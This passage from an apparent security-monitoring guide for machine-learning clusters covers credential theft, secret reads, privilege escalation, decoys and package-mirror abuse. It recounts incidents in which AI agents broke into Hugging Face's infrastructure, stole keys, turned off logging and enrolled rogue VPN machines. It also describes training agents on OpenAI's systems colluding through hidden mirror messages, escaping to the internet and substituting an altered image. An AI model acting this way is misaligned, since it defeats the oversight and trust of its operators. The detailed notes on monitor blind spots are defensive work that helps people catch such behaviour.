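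A safer method is to tie each profile to an exact version of the image. Before releasing a new image, the team runs it on a fixed set of test datasets in an isolated environment and compares its behaviour with the old profile. Someone approves each difference and notes the reason. During a gradual release, old and new images run side by side, so the monitoring system should use the scheduler's record to choose the profile for each job.

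A malicious package can also enter the image through an update, so a change is not safe just because it arrived with one. A new helper process may need only a brief check, but approval of a new destination or secret should wait until someone can explain why the converter needs it. Elastic similarly recommends tuning alerts for noisy events, such as repeated package installations, according to process lineage and the machine's role, while keeping alerts for credential collection and unusual destinations on even when an approved program triggers them.

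Exceptions to a profile need end dates. If the team permits a second storage location during a week-long migration and forgets to revoke the permission, an intruder can use that location months later without violating the profile.

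## Metadata queries and the use of cloud credentials

A monitoring team can notice the theft of a cloud credential when a process in the job requests it or when someone uses it afterwards. The request is hard to judge because ordinary jobs routinely make the same one. The later use is often easier, since an intruder usually works from a different place and makes calls that the job never would.

### How a job gets a credential

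On AWS, a program first asks the metadata service to open a session. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* explains that the program chooses how long the session lasts, from one second to six hours, and receives a session token. The program then sends this token with its request for the node role's credentials. The service returns an access key, a secret key, another token and an expiry time.

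According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, and AWS's software libraries fetch them automatically.

On Azure, the program sends one request with a fixed header and the name of the service it needs to access. If the machine has several identities, the program may also have to name one. According to Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM*, the reply contains a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The token in Microsoft's example lasts about an hour. Any code on the machine can get a token for any identity available there.

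Google Cloud's metadata server also requires a fixed header and returns an access token. If workload identity is switched on, the token is for the pod's own identity. Otherwise, it is for the service account attached to the machine. KubeQuest, a Kubernetes study guide, lists this account as Google's counterpart to the node role.

### What headers, session tokens and hop limits change

The required headers protect against request forgery, in which an outsider gets a service to fetch an address for them. An outsider who controls only the address usually cannot add a header, so the metadata service rejects the request. AWS's session token gives similar protection because an outsider can seldom forge the kind of request that opens a session. Both providers also reject requests with a header that proxies commonly add to forwarded traffic, although AWS checks for it only when a program opens a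 session.

These protections don't stop code already running in the job, because that code can send any headers. Tenable's *The Azure Metadata Protection You Didn’t Know Was There* describes a further check in some of Azure's managed services, where the request must include two values from the job's environment variables. Code inside the job can normally read those values.

AWS's session token is easy to confuse with the role credentials it gives access to. AWS says that the token works only from the machine where the session began. Stolen credentials, however, will work from another machine unless the customer has added a rule against it.

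A hop limit is the number of network steps a packet can take before the network discards it. AWS sets a hop limit on the reply that carries the session token. A pod usually has its own network, one step away from the node's, so a reply with a limit of one reaches the node but not the pod. A limit of two allows the reply to reach the pod. Pods that use host networking share the node's network, so they can still reach the metadata service when the limit is one.

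The limit protects a node only if the node also refuses the older version of the service, which needs no session token. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* points out that refusing the older version is not enough by itself either, because a pod can open its own session if the limit is two.

AWS's defaults and advice on the hop limit vary. Its description of the newer service gives a default of one, but *IMDSv2* gives two for machines that run Amazon Linux 2023, so that containers can reach the service. *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* also advises two for any machine that will host containers, whereas AWS's guidance on identity in Kubernetes clusters recommends one when pods do not need the node's permissions. A limit of two keeps older jobs working but lets pods reach the node role. A team should check the setting on its own nodes,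 since the default depends on how they were created.

### How workload identity replaces the node role

IAM Roles for Service Accounts is one of two forms of workload identity that AWS offers. Kubernetes gives the pod a signed token that names its service account. When the job needs a cloud service, AWS's library sends this token to AWS, which checks the signature and returns temporary credentials for the role linked to that account. The job does not need the metadata service to get these credentials.

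With EKS Pod Identity, which AWS launched in 2023, the library sends the pod's token to an agent on the node, and the agent obtains the credentials. AWS labels the resulting session with the pod's name and unique identifier. AWS intends these labels for access rules, but they should also help a team trace a cloud request to one job.

With either form, the job no longer needs the node role but may still be able to use it. According to AWS, the library tries workload identity first, so a mistake in the setup can make a legitimate job query the metadata service instead. On older versions of Kubernetes, for example, a container that did not run as root needed an extra setting to read its workload-identity token.

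Workload identity also leaves a way to steal credentials without a metadata query. AWS warns that if a service account has a cloud role, anyone who obtains an exposed token for the account can exchange it for the role's credentials. A team would have to look for that exchange in the cloud audit log.

### The breach that took 86 seconds

Sharma and Sedai reconstructed an intrusion from the records of a Kubernetes cluster on Azure. A malicious package entered an inference pod, and 86 seconds later identity credentials left the cluster. The intruder did not need to exploit a catalogued software vulnerability or escape the container, because the pod already had permission to request credentials.

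Neither the installation nor the request for credentials stood out. Inference pods contact the metadata service for legitimate reasons, and hostile requests use the same address and headers, so a rule that examines only those details cannot distinguish the two.

In the incidents Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, the harmful code arrived through the customer's own release process. They describe an intruder who takes over an identity in the build system, alters a model file and publishes it under the same version label with a genuine signature. The release system then promotes the file as usual. They conclude that detection has to happen before the file reaches the pod, because an analyst who looks later will see only routine activity.

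That conclusion goes a little too far, since a team can also consider which process made the request and what happened before it. But the team would have to do so quickly. A rule that runs every five minutes, like Elastic's rule for suspicious metadata requests, has at most a 29% chance of running during a given 86-second period. The chance of catching the theft in time is lower still, because the rule has to run after the request and before the credentials leave.

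In their post, Sharma and Sedai do not date the incident or say when in the 86 seconds the pod requested credentials, and they leave the full reconstruction to a recorded talk. They say that breaches lasting hours or days are still the norm, so the case is better evidence of how fast a theft can be than of the typical speed.

The post also reports that 51% of the workload identities observed in production were completely inactive, though it does not say how long an identity had to go unused to count. A team can delete an unused identity or, if it has to stay, write a simple rule that raises an alert whenever anything requests its credentials.

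### Telling a hostile query from an ordinary one

Since the request itself reveals so little, a team has to judge it by its context.

| What to check | Ordinary | Suspicious | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process lineage | The job's main program, using the provider's library | A shell, a download tool or a package installer | A malicious package can run inside the main program |
| Time since the job started | At start-up, at first use of storage, or near a credential's expiry | At a point when the job has no cloud work to do | A converter may not need the cloud until it uploads its output |
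| Preceding installation | None, or only packages in the job profile | An unfamiliar package a minute or two earlier | Many jobs install packages and then contact storage |
| Identity requested | The job's own | The node role, or another job's identity | A faulty workload-identity setup |

On AWS, the requested identity is the most useful of these signals, because a converter with its own identity does not need the node role. A setup mistake could still cause a job to request that role, but it usually affects every job of the same type from the day someone makes it. A mistake is therefore a much less likely explanation if only one worker out of hundreds requests the node role. On Azure, a team can check whether the request names an identity that belongs to another job. Checking the identity is less useful on Google Cloud with workload identity, because the metadata server chooses the identity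 for the pod.

Process lineage would have helped in the July intrusion, when the agents' control script on Hugging Face's workers requested node-role credentials. The script was not part of the converter, so a kernel-event sensor could have shown an unfamiliar process contacting the metadata service. Lineage is less reliable against a malicious package like the one in Microsoft's case, because once the inference server loads the package, its code can send the request from the server's own process.

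The expected timing of credential requests depends on the type of job. An inference server that runs for weeks will renew its credentials many times, on a fairly regular schedule. A 65-second conversion job should need credentials once or twice, so an extra request stands out more.

A team should be careful about using request counts to detect anomalies, because many requests in a short time may come from a job that is following Microsoft's instructions. Microsoft advises programs to retry when its metadata service is busy or updating, and suggests five attempts with pauses that grow to about 30 seconds.

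What the process requested also matters, because a request for credentials is more worrying than one for the machine's location. These requests travel as unencrypted web traffic, so a sensor on the node can tell them apart if it inspects the packets rather than recording only the address.

### Watching the service or blocking it

A team whose jobs have their own identities can block pods from the metadata service instead of judging each request. On AWS, the team can disable the older version of the service and set the hop limit to one. AWS also suggests a network policy, which is a Kubernetes rule that limits the addresses a pod may contact. Datadog recommends using this policy as a second layer. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* suggests firewall rules on the machine that give access only to processes that need the service.

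Once access to the metadata service is blocked and every legitimate job has stopped using it, a pod that still tries to reach it is either misconfigured or doing something it should not. An alert on blocked attempts should therefore have much higher precision than an alert on every request when access was open.

A blocked attempt is useful as a signal only if it leaves a record. With a hop limit, the pod's request reaches the metadata service, but the reply gets lost on the way back. The job waits until the request times out, and there is no refusal to log. A network policy can produce a log entry if the cluster's network software supports logging. Otherwise, the team needs a kernel-event sensor to record the attempt.

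Blocking pods' access to the metadata service will break jobs that depend on the node role. AWS warns that pods without workload identity lose the node's permissions, and that jobs built with older versions of its library may need an update before they can use workload identity. It also advises against switching the metadata service off for the whole machine, because some software that manages the node relies on it. The address range in AWS's example network policy includes the address of the Pod Identity agent, so the policy could block the agent too. A team that uses the agent should test the policy before applying it everywhere.

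The block does not cover pods with host networking if it relies on the hop limit, and an intruder who controls the node can get around it. It also does not protect credentials in a job's environment variables, such as those the agents took in July.

For conversion jobs on AWS and Azure, blocking access to the metadata service is the better choice because these jobs can run entirely on a workload identity. The team should first move the jobs to workload identities, then fix any that still contact the service, and only then turn on the block and the alert. Monitoring access is better for jobs that cannot yet give up the node role. It is also the only option on Google Cloud when jobs get their workload identity through the metadata server.

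### When someone else uses the credential

An attacker has to call the cloud provider to make much use of a stolen credential, and the cloud audit log records many of those calls. The source address is often the clearest sign of theft. A worker's credentials should be used only from the platform's own network, so a call from an unrelated hosting company needs an explanation.

An intruder who has just found a credential often starts with an identity check, which returns the credential's account and role. A converter doesn't need this check because its settings already specify where to read and write. Discovery calls often follow, listing the machines, stored data or secrets that the credential can reach. Some deployment tools also make both kinds of call, so a rule that flags either will be more precise if it covers only the roles that processing jobs use.

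Elastic has ready-made rules for several of these signs. One detects the first time an identity makes an identity check, and another detects a temporary credential used from several internet addresses. A third detects a machine's role making an identity check from a new network operator (the company that runs a block of internet addresses). Because this rule groups addresses by operator, a new address from a familiar operator doesn't trigger an alert.

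GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, has built-in alerts for when a machine's credentials are used elsewhere. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* rates the alert for use outside AWS as high severity. AWS (2022) added detection of use from another AWS account, so an intruder can no longer avoid an alert simply by renting an AWS machine. The severity drops to medium if the other account belongs to the same GuardDuty setup. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud and Google's Security Command Center are comparable services with their own rules.

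AWS lists several legitimate causes of these alerts:

- **Traffic through a company's own gateway.** If a cloud machine's traffic reaches the internet through the company's office network or data centre, AWS sees the gateway's address and treats it as outside AWS.
- **Traffic through a shared hub.** Some companies route several accounts' traffic through one central account, so the credentials appear to be in use there.
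- **Exported credentials.** An authorized person may copy a machine's credentials and use them elsewhere, which AWS discourages but permits.

For the gateway and the hub, AWS suggests a rule that suppresses alerts from the known address range or account. Such a rule also suppresses alerts about an intruder who uses the same route. In July, the agents joined Hugging Face's corporate VPN. If a platform had suppressed alerts for its VPN's internet address, an intruder on that VPN could use stolen credentials without triggering this alert.

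If activity from a remote address continues, GuardDuty's model learns to treat the activity as expected and stops raising the alert, although it reassesses the address if the behaviour changes. This reduces repeated false alarms, but a team that ignores the first alert may not get another. Somebody therefore has to investigate the first one, even if it looks like a routing quirk.

The alerts cover the credentials of AWS machines, Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand) and tasks in AWS's own container service. In its descriptions, AWS does not mention credentials that a Kubernetes pod gets through workload identity. A team that moves its jobs to workload identity should use a test credential from outside and see whether an alert appears. If none does, the team can write its own rule on the source addresses in the audit log.

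A separate set of GuardDuty alerts uses a machine-learning model to find unusual calls, based on who made each call, where it came from and what it requested. By default, GuardDuty rates unusual discovery as low severity, unusual secret reads as medium, and unusual calls associated with copying data out as high. A team that responds only to high-severity alerts could miss the early steps, when there is still time to revoke the credential.

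### Credentials replayed from eleven addresses

In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) describes an intrusion that his employer, Sysdig, observed on 10 May 2026. It began in a marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser. The notebook was reachable from the internet and had a known flaw that let a stranger run commands on its host.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
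| 18:23:44 | The intruder connected to the notebook |
| 18:24:14 | The intruder began searching files and environment variables for credentials |
| 19:26:31 | The first call to AWS with a stolen key was an identity check |
| 19:26:52 | The intruder first requested an SSH key, used to log in to other machines, from AWS's secret store |
| 19:30:30 | The intruder used the SSH key to log in to a server that led to the internal network |
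| 19:32:23 | The last of eight SSH sessions copied tables from an internal database |

Clark writes in his summary that the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline adds up to almost 69 minutes. He also mentions a four-minute gap between the credential search and the first AWS call, but in the timeline the call comes 62 minutes after the search began. The longer gap fits better with his statement that the notebook session had ended 48 minutes before the call. If the session did end then, a responder who waited for the AWS call would have found no active session on the notebook.

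The intruder requested the SSH key 12 times in 22 seconds, from 11 addresses, sending each request separately through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations. Clark says this defeats detection based on source addresses. It would defeat a rule that counts calls from each address, because almost every address made only one, but a rule that groups calls by credential would have detected one credential used from 11 addresses in 22 seconds.

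Grouping the addresses by network operator would also have helped, since they all belonged to Cloudflare's network. If the stolen key's owner did not normally use it from that network, even the first identity check would have been unusual. The team could have had an alert 21 seconds before the first request for the SSH key, but only if its audit records arrived that fast. CloudTrail usually takes minutes to deliver records, so a more realistic aim would have been to revoke the key before the intruder used it again.

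Clark believes that an AI agent chose the later steps as it went along. Checking an identity, then listing secrets and reading one, would have been suspicious whoever or whatever chose the steps.

In Clark's account, the intruder took the credentials from the notebook's host by searching configuration files, a cloud credentials file and the environment variables of running processes. Nothing in the account involves the metadata service, so neither blocking the service nor alerting on requests to it would have stopped or detected the theft. File-access records from the host could have shown the theft an hour before the first AWS call.

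## Secret reads and privilege changes

Besides cloud credentials, a processing job may hold database passwords, keys for joining a private network and keys for signing other credentials. A monitoring team's ability to see a job read one of these secrets depends on where the platform keeps it. Attempts to gain more privileges in a Kubernetes cluster are usually easier to see, because most go through the control plane and appear in its audit log.

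### Which reads leave a trace

| Where the secret is | How a job reads it | What records the read | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | From its own memory | Nothing | The read itself |
| File in the pod | By opening the file | Kernel-event sensor, if it records file opens | What the job does with the contents |
| Kubernetes Secret object | By asking the control plane | Kubernetes audit log | Reads of copies already in pods |
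| Cloud secret store | By asking the cloud provider | Cloud audit log, if the customer has enabled records of reads | Later use of a copy the job kept |

The operating system places environment variables in a program's memory when the program starts. Reading one afterwards takes no system call, so a kernel-event sensor does not record it. Delinea, which sells credential-management software, adds in its analysis of the July intrusion, *Every credential was a read* (2026), that environment variables have no access control or expiry date.

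A sensor can still detect some indirect reads. Linux also presents each process's environment variables as a file, and the malicious HDF5 dataset made a worker open that file. Elastic has rules to detect tools that collect secrets from environment variables or search files for several kinds of secret at once. But a malicious package running inside the job's main process can read the variables without opening the file or starting a tool.

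Reading a secret from a file does take a system call, but a job has to open its own credential file to work, so the useful details are which process opened the file and whether it belongs to that job. An intruder with root access on a node can also read the copies of secrets in other pods on that node. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a post drafted with AI tools and reviewed by a person, points out that such reads produce no request to the control plane.

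Encrypting Kubernetes Secrets in storage does not stop an account with permission to read them from doing so, because the control plane decrypts them for that account. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an account without that permission can still see a Secret's value if it can create a pod that uses the Secret. The audit log then shows that the account created a pod, but not that it read the Secret, so a team should check which Secrets each new pod uses.

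### Catching the use of a secret

Even when reading a secret leaves no trace, the system that accepts the secret may record its use. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the agents opened an internal database at 19:59 UTC on 11 July with a fixed password from a worker's environment. The database's log could have shown the login, and Hugging Face later used that log to confirm the agents had changed nothing. But the login apparently came from Hugging Face's own nodes, so a check for unfamiliar addresses might not have flagged it. Giving each type of job its own database password would make it easier to tell whether such a login was legitimate.

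A platform can also keep the secret out of the job. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software that Hugging Face used, recommends and sells a proxy that receives a job's request, adds the credential and forwards it. The proxy can log every use, and the job has no credential to leak. An intruder inside the job could still send requests through the proxy, but only while they control the job. Tailscale says most of its customers have not looked at its proxy yet.

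The use of a stolen signing key is harder to detect. The agents took a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens themselves. The service that normally issued the tokens wasn't involved, so it had nothing to log. Comparing logs can still reveal a forgery, and Delinea's conclusion that detection has "nothing to work with" is too strong. If the issuer logs an identifier for each token, and other services log the identifiers they accept, an accepted token missing from the issuer's log is probably forged. This comparison finds the forgery only after a service has accepted the token.

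### Secret requests in the Kubernetes audit log

Five kinds of request in the Kubernetes audit log deserve a rule. Legitimate software makes all of them, so each rule needs exclusions.

| Request | Who makes it legitimately | What to exclude | What should still raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing Secrets | Operators, storage drivers, deployment tools | Named accounts, in the namespaces they manage | A list by a job's account, or across the whole cluster |
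| Reading several Secrets quickly | The same, plus Kubernetes' own controllers | Named accounts, for successful reads | Reads by a job's account, including failed ones |
| Checking one's own permissions | Deployment tools, management consoles, security scanners | Accounts that a period of observation shows to be regular users | A check by a node's, a driver's or a job's account |
| Requesting a token for another account | The kubelet on each node | A node's account, if a matching pod is on that node | No matching pod, or an unusually long-lived token |
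| Creating a pod with host access | Kubernetes' own controllers, on behalf of storage, network, GPU and monitoring software | Named software and images, in their own namespaces | A pod that a job's or driver's account creates directly |

The Kubernetes documentation warns that permission to list Secrets also gives access to their contents. Elastic's rule *Kubernetes Secrets List Across Cluster or Sensitive Namespaces* flags requests to list Secrets across the whole cluster or in two important namespaces, which are named divisions of a cluster. A list request doesn't name the Secrets it returns, so a rule that protects one Secret also has to cover list requests for its namespace.

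Elastic's *Kubernetes Secret get or list from Node or Pod Service Account* lists programs that legitimately read secrets, including storage drivers, tools that deploy software from a code repository, and operators (programs that manage other software in the cluster). It suggests observing normal activity, then excluding known service accounts, namespaces or client names. The client name is a poor choice on its own because the sender can set it to anything.

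An exclusion that names only the service account is risky too. In July, the agents obtained tokens for a storage driver's accounts and, according to Delinea, then used such tokens to read Secrets. A rule that ignored all activity by storage drivers' accounts would have missed those reads. A safer exclusion covers only one account's reads of particular Secrets from the addresses where its own pods run.

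Elastic's *Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects* raises an alert when the same account, address and client request at least three different Secrets. The rule looks back six minutes and leaves out two of Kubernetes' own controllers and the records of Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters. It also counts failed requests, because they can show an intruder which Secrets exist and where its permissions end. Rulehound's *GKE Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects* describes a version for Google's clusters that exempts system accounts only when their reads succeed. This limit is sensible for any exclusion, since a system component should seldom ask for Secrets it isn't allowed to read.

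### One Secret with 136 keys

Delinea reports that between 20:23 and 21:32 UTC on 11 July, the agents read a number of Secrets, including one production object that held 136 keys. Elastic's rapid-read rule counts objects, so it would have counted reading all 136 keys as one read. Reading the other Secrets might have triggered the rule, but only if the agents requested three within six minutes from the same account, address and client.

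A better rule for this object would list the accounts that need it and raise an alert the first time any other account reads it. To write such rules, the team needs an inventory of its Secrets that records how many keys each one holds and what those keys open. The audit log does not provide this information because it should omit the contents of Secrets.

Intelliway puts the read at 20:23 and the first use of a VPN key from the object at 21:23. An alert on the read might have given Hugging Face an hour to revoke that key. But the timing is uncertain, because in OpenAI's account the agents already had a VPN key at 20:18.

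Giving each key its own Secret, readable only by the job that needed it, would have helped more than any rule. A stolen job account would then have exposed only one key. An intruder with wider permissions would have had to make either 136 requests, the third of which could have triggered the rapid-read rule, or one list request, which the listing rule covers.

### 181 enrolments with one key

According to Tailscale's post, the agents used the stolen key to add 181 machines to Hugging Face's private network. The key was reusable and meant for adding the short-lived machines that build and test software, so it was normal for new machines to join with it.

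According to Intelliway, each of the agents' machines had a random name and a new address. Counting enrolments by key would have shown one key adding machines all night, whereas counting them by machine or address would have shown 181 unrelated events. Even a high count per key might come from a busy build system, and Hugging Face has not published its usual number of enrolments.

Matching enrolments to builds requires no threshold. Suppose the build system started 40 machines one night and 60 machines enrolled with the key. At least 20 of those enrolments have no matching build, and the team can find them by comparing times and addresses. The records have to come from the VPN's enrolment log, because the agents had switched off the software's logging on their own machines.

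The first enrolment was suspicious on its own, so the team would not have needed to wait for a large number of them. Intelliway describes the first machine, which enrolled at 21:23 on 11 July, as the compromised node, and a node that runs dataset jobs has no reason to join the network as a build machine. The agents began adding their outside machines 3 hours and 40 minutes later, at 01:03 the next morning. If these times are right, the outside machine that joined the VPN at 22:59 on 12 July arrived more than a day after the first enrolment.

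### Requests for more privilege

Kubernetes lets an account check its own permissions. Management consoles do this to decide which buttons to show, and deployment tools and security scanners do it too. trackr.live recommends observing each cluster for a couple of weeks to find the accounts that regularly make these checks, then raising an alert when any other account makes one. A check by a node's account is particularly suspicious, because the kubelet has no need to find out its permissions in the namespace for system components. In July, the agents used tokens they had obtained for a storage driver's accounts to check those accounts' permissions, so the rule should cover drivers' accounts too.

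An intruder can also learn its permissions by trying many requests and seeing which fail. Elastic's *Kubernetes Potential Endpoint Permission Enumeration Attempt Detected* notes that an administrator troubleshooting access rules or a new component starting up can produce the same pattern. The release record should show whether a component is new. detection.fyi's *Kubernetes Multi-Resource Discovery* adds that established controllers tend to request the same few kinds of object repeatedly. They are less likely to make a burst of requests for namespaces, workloads and roles within a minute.

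Requests for tokens are much more common. Each kubelet requests tokens for the pods on its node and replaces them before they expire, so a few hundred pods produce a constant stream of requests. trackr.live proposes matching each node's request to a pod on that node that uses the token's account. This needs an up-to-date table of pods and nodes, which the post warns can stop updating without anyone noticing.

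The match might not have caught the July requests. The agents had identified themselves to the control plane as a node and asked for tokens for a storage driver. Storage drivers commonly run a pod on every node, and if one was running on that node, the requests would have passed the match. The token lifetime could still have revealed them, since the agents' tokens lasted 24 hours and an ordinary pod's lasts an hour by default. Checking the lifetime requires an audit log that keeps the details of the request, but the log should not keep the response, which contains the token.

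### Pods with host access

Storage drivers, network software and kernel-event sensors need some access to their node's files, processes or network. Kubernetes usually creates their pods through a controller that places one on each node, so the controller appears in the audit log as the creator. The team can exclude that controller from the rule for new pods, but then needs a separate rule for accounts that set what the controller runs.

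trackr.live reports that the agents created their privileged pod directly, rather than through such a controller, by using a storage driver's permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. A storage driver's own pods may be privileged, but the driver rarely has a reason to create others. The exclusion should therefore cover the driver's own pods but not pods that the driver's account creates.

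Malicious packages have used the same technique. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two versions of litellm, a popular Python package, contained code that collected Kubernetes Secrets and deployed privileged pods to every node. If a job's account did this, both the pods' privileges and the number of nodes would be unusual.

An admission policy can stop these pods and produce a better signal, because the audit log records each refusal with the account that made the request. Once the team has exempted the software that needs host access, any further refusal comes from a mistake or from something that should not be there. Kubernetes' built-in policy has a mode that records violations without refusing them, so the team can identify legitimate software that needs an exemption before enforcement breaks it.

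Hatagale argues that a policy against such pods would have blocked the agents' path to root access. That holds only if they created a new pod. If they entered one that was already running, as OpenAI describes, the policy would not have applied.

Other refusals are useful in the same way. Delinea counts 84 refused operations against the credential store and cluster keys in July. A dataset worker should have no refusals of this kind, so even one would justify a look.

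### Why GPU nodes complicate the alerts

GPU nodes need the elevated privileges that Sharma and Sedai describe, so a rule that flags every privileged container would constantly raise alerts on healthy GPU nodes. There may also be no privilege change to detect, because an intruder who takes over a container that already has these privileges can reach the node without sending a request to the control plane.

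Teams usually respond by exempting GPU nodes from the rule, which leaves the most powerful containers unwatched. On many clusters, only the software that installs the GPU drivers and assigns GPUs to jobs needs to be privileged, so the team can exempt that software by image and service account and keep the rule for everything else, including the training jobs' own pods.

If the jobs need elevated privileges, the team has to look for what an intruder would do with those privileges. A kernel-event sensor can show a training process opening another pod's service-account token or files that belong to the node. The audit log can show someone using the node's account from an unfamiliar client.

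### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential has no legitimate use, so the team does not have to decide whether a particular use looks normal. A million ordinary jobs should produce no alerts, so decoys have high precision even when very few jobs are compromised.

Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, recommends decoy credentials after the July intrusion. He says that the agents' individual probes fell below the thresholds for escalation, and that agents cannot easily tell real credentials from decoys. His post promotes a paper he co-wrote and describes no test of that second claim. Delinea's account gives some indirect support, as it says the agents also used exposed credentials they had found for four accounts on four public services, which suggests they would be likely to try a decoy too.

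The best places for decoys are those an intruder searches early:

- **A worker's environment variables.** A fake cloud key here would have been among the first things the agents collected in July.
- **A Kubernetes Secret.** The name should suggest something valuable, such as a database backup, and no pod should use it.
- **A credentials file on the node.** An intruder who has left the container may look here for the node's own keys.
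- **A Secret that holds real keys.** An intruder who copied all 136 keys and tested them would have tested the decoy too.

Each place should have its own decoy, so the alert shows where the intruder found it. The decoy should have no permissions, but the system it appears to open must record attempts to use it. The team should test that it does, because some services do not log failed logins.

The team can also raise an alert on any read of a decoy Secret. This produces more false alarms than an alert on use, because operators and backup tools that list a whole namespace will read the decoy too. Some security scanners test the credentials they find, so they can also trigger an alert on use. The team can exclude these tools by account and address, but an intruder who takes over a scanner could then use the decoy unnoticed.

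A decoy raises no alert if the intruder never tries it. The agents who took the VPN key already had what they needed, and someone who knows the platform may go straight to the right Secret. A decoy can also look out of place, for instance if it is the only key that nobody has replaced in two years. Even if the intruder tries the decoy, the alert may come too late. An intruder who tests every key at once will use the real ones within seconds of the decoy, while the cloud audit log can take minutes to arrive.

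## Package activity and outbound connections

A package brings other people's code into a processing job, and an outbound connection lets that code fetch instructions or send data out. Package installations and outbound connections are so common on machine-learning clusters that a rule flagging either one would raise alerts constantly. A monitoring team therefore needs to know which packages each type of job normally installs and which connections it normally makes. The team also needs to watch the package mirror, because a job can use it to reach outside the cluster.

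### Why jobs install packages while they run

Machine-learning programs often depend on dozens of libraries, whose versions must be compatible with each other, the GPU driver and Python. Building a container image for every combination takes time and storage, so many teams keep one general image and let each job install any other libraries it needs when it starts. Some programs also install packages while running. Sharma and Sedai, for example, mention inference servers that update themselves.

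If a package arrives as source code, the installer runs its build script with the job's permissions. The installer normally just unpacks a wheel, which is a prebuilt package, and the wheel's code first runs when the job imports the library. A harmful wheel can therefore install without any odd behaviour and act an hour later from inside the job's main process.

### What makes an installation suspicious

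One of four useful checks is to compare the packages a job installs with its lock file. The lock file lists the exact version of every package the job should install, usually with a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the package file's contents.

| Feature | Why it matters | Ordinary explanation | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package or version is not in the lock file | Nobody chose it for this job | An incomplete lock file, or someone trying out a library in a notebook | Package-mirror log |
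| The release is very new | Few people have had time to notice harmful code | A job that always takes the latest version, or an urgent security fix | Release dates held by the mirror |
| A shell starts during installation | The package is running commands | A package that compiles code for the GPU | Kernel-event sensor |
| The job makes a new connection soon afterwards | The code may be sending credentials or fetching more code | A library that downloads a model on first use | Kernel-event sensor, DNS log |

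The lock-file check needs the least judgment. It should cover indirect dependencies (packages that other packages require) and compare hashes as well as version numbers, so that it catches an altered file under an approved version. It does not help if the lock file is already wrong, which can happen when a tool updates the file automatically and adds a harmful release.

A package mirror can withhold any release published in, say, the past seven days. Requests for newer releases then fail and leave a record. The delay protects the platform only if somebody finds the harmful code during that week. It also holds back security fixes, so the team needs a quick way to approve exceptions.

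Starting a shell is weak evidence of a problem when a package is compiling its own code. A wheel has nothing to compile, so a shell that starts during its installation needs an explanation. For either kind of package, a process that opens credential files is more worrying than one that starts a compiler.

The connection check needs a time limit. A limit of five minutes after installation would have covered the inference-pod breach in which credentials were sent out after 86 seconds, but not a package that made its first connection an hour later. Many jobs contact storage immediately after installing packages, so the rule should count only destinations outside the job profile.

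The Hacker News reported two harmful versions of litellm, which would have passed a check against a list of approved package names because litellm was already popular. A lock file that named an earlier version would have kept them out. If a job installed the latest version, the team would have had to notice what the code did next. Collecting Kubernetes Secrets and creating privileged pods both involve requests to the control plane, so the team could have seen them in the audit log before any data left the cluster.

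### How OpenAI's package mirror became a message board

Many of OpenAI's jobs for training and testing agents used the same credential for the company's package mirror. According to OpenAI, an agent wrote the first known file to the mirror on 20 April 2026.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on links it could not open. It tried to make the mirror fetch them and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and wrote a note to the mirror asking any agent that had the database to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and adding their own. The shared credential let them write to the mirror, so they did not need a software flaw.

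Agents first used a flaw to reach the internet through a package mirror on 26 May. A mirror must make outside requests to fetch packages, so a job that can choose the address of those requests can reach the internet without opening an outside connection itself.

In early July, after an outage and an alert, OpenAI rebuilt the mirror. It removed the shared credential from new jobs and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuilt mirror came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside site through it less than 47 hours later. That afternoon they restarted the message board by writing messages in the names of new folders. They later developed ways to address particular agents, share tools and settle conflicts between agents' actions.

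Agents also tampered with what the mirror supplied. On 9 July, they made it store an altered container image under the name of a trusted one, so a job that requested the trusted image could have run the altered one. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. On 13 July, the agents used a specially made Ruby package to run their code on the mirror itself.

### What the mirror's records could have shown

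A job that installs packages has no reason to change the package mirror, so any upload, deletion or new folder from a job's account is suspicious, whatever it contains. A rule that flags these changes has to exclude the build system's account, which publishes packages, and the copies the mirror saves when it fetches a package for a job. If OpenAI had applied such a rule in April, it could have been alerted 36 days before agents first reached the internet through the mirror.

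The rule also has to cover every kind of request that changes something. A rule that covered only file uploads would have caught the notes in May but missed the folder names in July. Agents can also leave messages without creating a file or folder. OpenAI found that agents in training had put messages into web addresses that a shared index page recorded. An agent could do the same on a mirror by requesting a long package name that does not exist, if other jobs can see a list of recent requests.

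The mirror's outgoing requests need their own rule, because the job's flow log shows only that the job contacted the mirror, which is expected. A mirror needs to reach a short list of registries and the servers that hold their files. The first site agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, which does not belong on that list. A firewall that limited the mirror to that list could have blocked and recorded the request. Failed requests were worth reviewing too, because the rebuilt mirror had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, about 35 hours before one succeeded.

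Limiting the mirror to registries might not have stopped the altered container image, because it came from an account on an artifact-storage platform that mirrors may legitimately use. The team could detect such a substitution by comparing each stored image's hash with the one its publisher lists. Jobs can also request images by hash instead of by name, so that they reject altered contents.

Shared credentials make all these records harder to use. If a thousand jobs log in with one account, only their network addresses distinguish them in the mirror's log, and short jobs reuse addresses. OpenAI had listed poor attribution of network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address. A separate, short-lived credential for each job would have put the job's identity in the log. It would also have made tokens with unusual lifetimes easy to spot, such as the year-long access tokens that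 agents obtained from the mirror on 9 July.

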